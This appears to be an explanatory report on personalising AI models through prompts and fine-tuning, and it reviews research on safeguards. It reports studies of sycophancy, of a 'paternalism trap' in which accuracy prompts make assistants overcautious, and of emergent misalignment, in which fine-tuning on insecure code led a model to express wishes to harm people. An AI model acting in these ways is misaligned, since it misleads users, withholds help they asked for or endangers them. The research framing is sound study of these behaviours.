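On three of the five tests, training on the original answers reduced accuracy at least as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between chat logs and test questions. They also used almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, which may have increased the damage. Warmth may well reduce accuracy by itself, but how much is uncertain. A user who compared only the tone of the answers would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

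Both groups also asked for warmth in a system prompt, which is closer to how most tuning systems would work. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects than from training, though errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model when users stated false beliefs. Shi and colleagues found that the effects depended on the model and the task. A warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. It raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt led it to reason. But it lowered Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

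Prompts that ask for accuracy can have side effects too. *FIGS* (2026) tested three such prompts on four assistants, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three reduced sycophancy in every assistant, by 22 to 65 percentage points. But even a three-sentence prompt led three of the four assistants into what *FIGS* calls the paternalism trap, and explicitly allowing warmth didn't fully fix this for the two worst affected.

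### Narrow training with broad effects

Changing a model's weights can also affect its behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people when asked about other things. They called this emergent misalignment. It occurred in 20% of answers to eight questions they had picked because they gave interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

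Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both of two training runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends on minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

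The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment close to tuning for taste, in which a model was trained only on aesthetic preferences. A language model graded 54 of the trained model's 918 coherent answers to open questions (5.9%) as misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that another group had reported after training on harmful code. The result could mean that the usual measure picks up any unusual answer as well as real malice.

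These findings about emergent misalignment come from changing a model's weights, and they may not apply to changing its prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment that put harmful examples in the prompt. Examples of bad medical or security advice led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code had no effect. They also cite a case in which a single steering vector was enough to cause misalignment. A system that selects among ordinary personas gives the model no harmful examples, so it probably carries much less risk of this kind. A persona is also easy to undo, because deleting it restores the default assistant.

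### Staying close to the default

A common safeguard is to penalise the assistant for moving away from its default behaviour. The system then maximises

predicted utility − c × K

where K is the divergence from the default, as before, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning. At any given distance from the default, the penalty did not measurably improve the true score. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. It therefore helps if it stops the process near the peak, but with a real user the system can't see where the peak is.

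Early stopping also reduced emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last copy of each model without the effect. On average, these copies had already learned 93% of the task. A tuning system that changes weights should save a copy after every few updates and keep the earliest one that the user likes well enough. For prompts, the nearest equivalent is to limit how much each rewrite may change, as one version of PrefPO does.

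The system can also be cautious about unfamiliar candidates. APOHF adds a bonus for uncertainty when it picks a challenger, because it wants to learn. When the system makes its final selection, it should subtract one instead:

cautious score = h(x) − ν · s(x)

Suppose Tutor G has a predicted utility of 1.4 with an uncertainty of 0.9, and Tutor B has 1.1 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Subtracting the uncertainty (ν = 1) gives cautious scores of 0.5 and 0.9, so the student keeps Tutor B. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models on the same choices and measure how much they disagree. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies caution to picking the best of many answers, cites evidence that such groups of models reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it. The models can all make the same mistake, such as predicting high utility for short answers when the student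 chose them because they were correct.

### Held-back comparisons and the default

A system can detect overfitting by holding back some comparisons from both fitting the model and picking the winner. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection. This removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split their test questions, using one part to weight the shortlisted candidates and the other to score them. In tests on 11 models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned system was better than the default.

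The student won't make 64 extra comparisons. If she makes ten blind comparisons between her final tutor and the default on new questions, a tutor no better than the default will win at least eight of them 5% of the time. A tutor with a true win rate of 70% will do so only 38% of the time, so ten comparisons are better for ruling out a bad tutor than for confirming a good one.

Comparing the champion with the default during tuning also catches a gradual decline. Suppose every challenger has a utility 0.2 below the current champion's. Each still has a 45% chance of winning its comparison, so about nine challengers will take over in 20 rounds. The student ends up with a tutor about 1.8 below the one she started with, even though each replacement won its round. The default would then beat the champion 86% of the time, so even one comparison would probably reveal the decline.

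Hu and Tang prove that a similar drift occurs when rewrites are usually harmful and the system tests them on new questions each time, but they saw no overall decline in their main experiment, which reused the same questions. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did no better than keeping any rewrite that scored higher. For a short session, regular comparisons with the default are probably a better use of the student's time than a demanding test in every round.

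### Limits outside the user's choice

Comparisons can't cover everything an assistant may be asked, so developers also fix some behaviour in advance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company divides its instructions into hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult her for fun, but not the rule against helping to build a bomb. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company last revised the Model Spec in August 2026, clarifying how assistants should handle false premises and adding a section on being clear about their limits.

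Anthropic relies mostly on explaining its reasons to the model, but it also keeps a few absolute prohibitions. *Claude's new constitution* says that fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

Hard rules of this kind address extreme harm. The recipe assistant's curt reply about medicines might not break any of them, because users can generally ask for short answers. Designers of tuning systems therefore need narrower limits as well. For example, the system could apply the winning persona only to cooking questions and use the default for medical ones. Shi and colleagues found some support for matching tone to the task. When they prompted GPT-4o-mini to be warm only on emotional subjects, its mathematics score stayed within about one point of the original and its trivia score was its highest.

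If tuning changes the weights, the limits also need some protection from the tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which even harmless training raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.5% in some models. Cai and colleagues suggest pairing the personal reward model with a shared safety model that filters the answers. The user's choices would not affect this filter, so it would work the same way however far her assistant had moved from the default.
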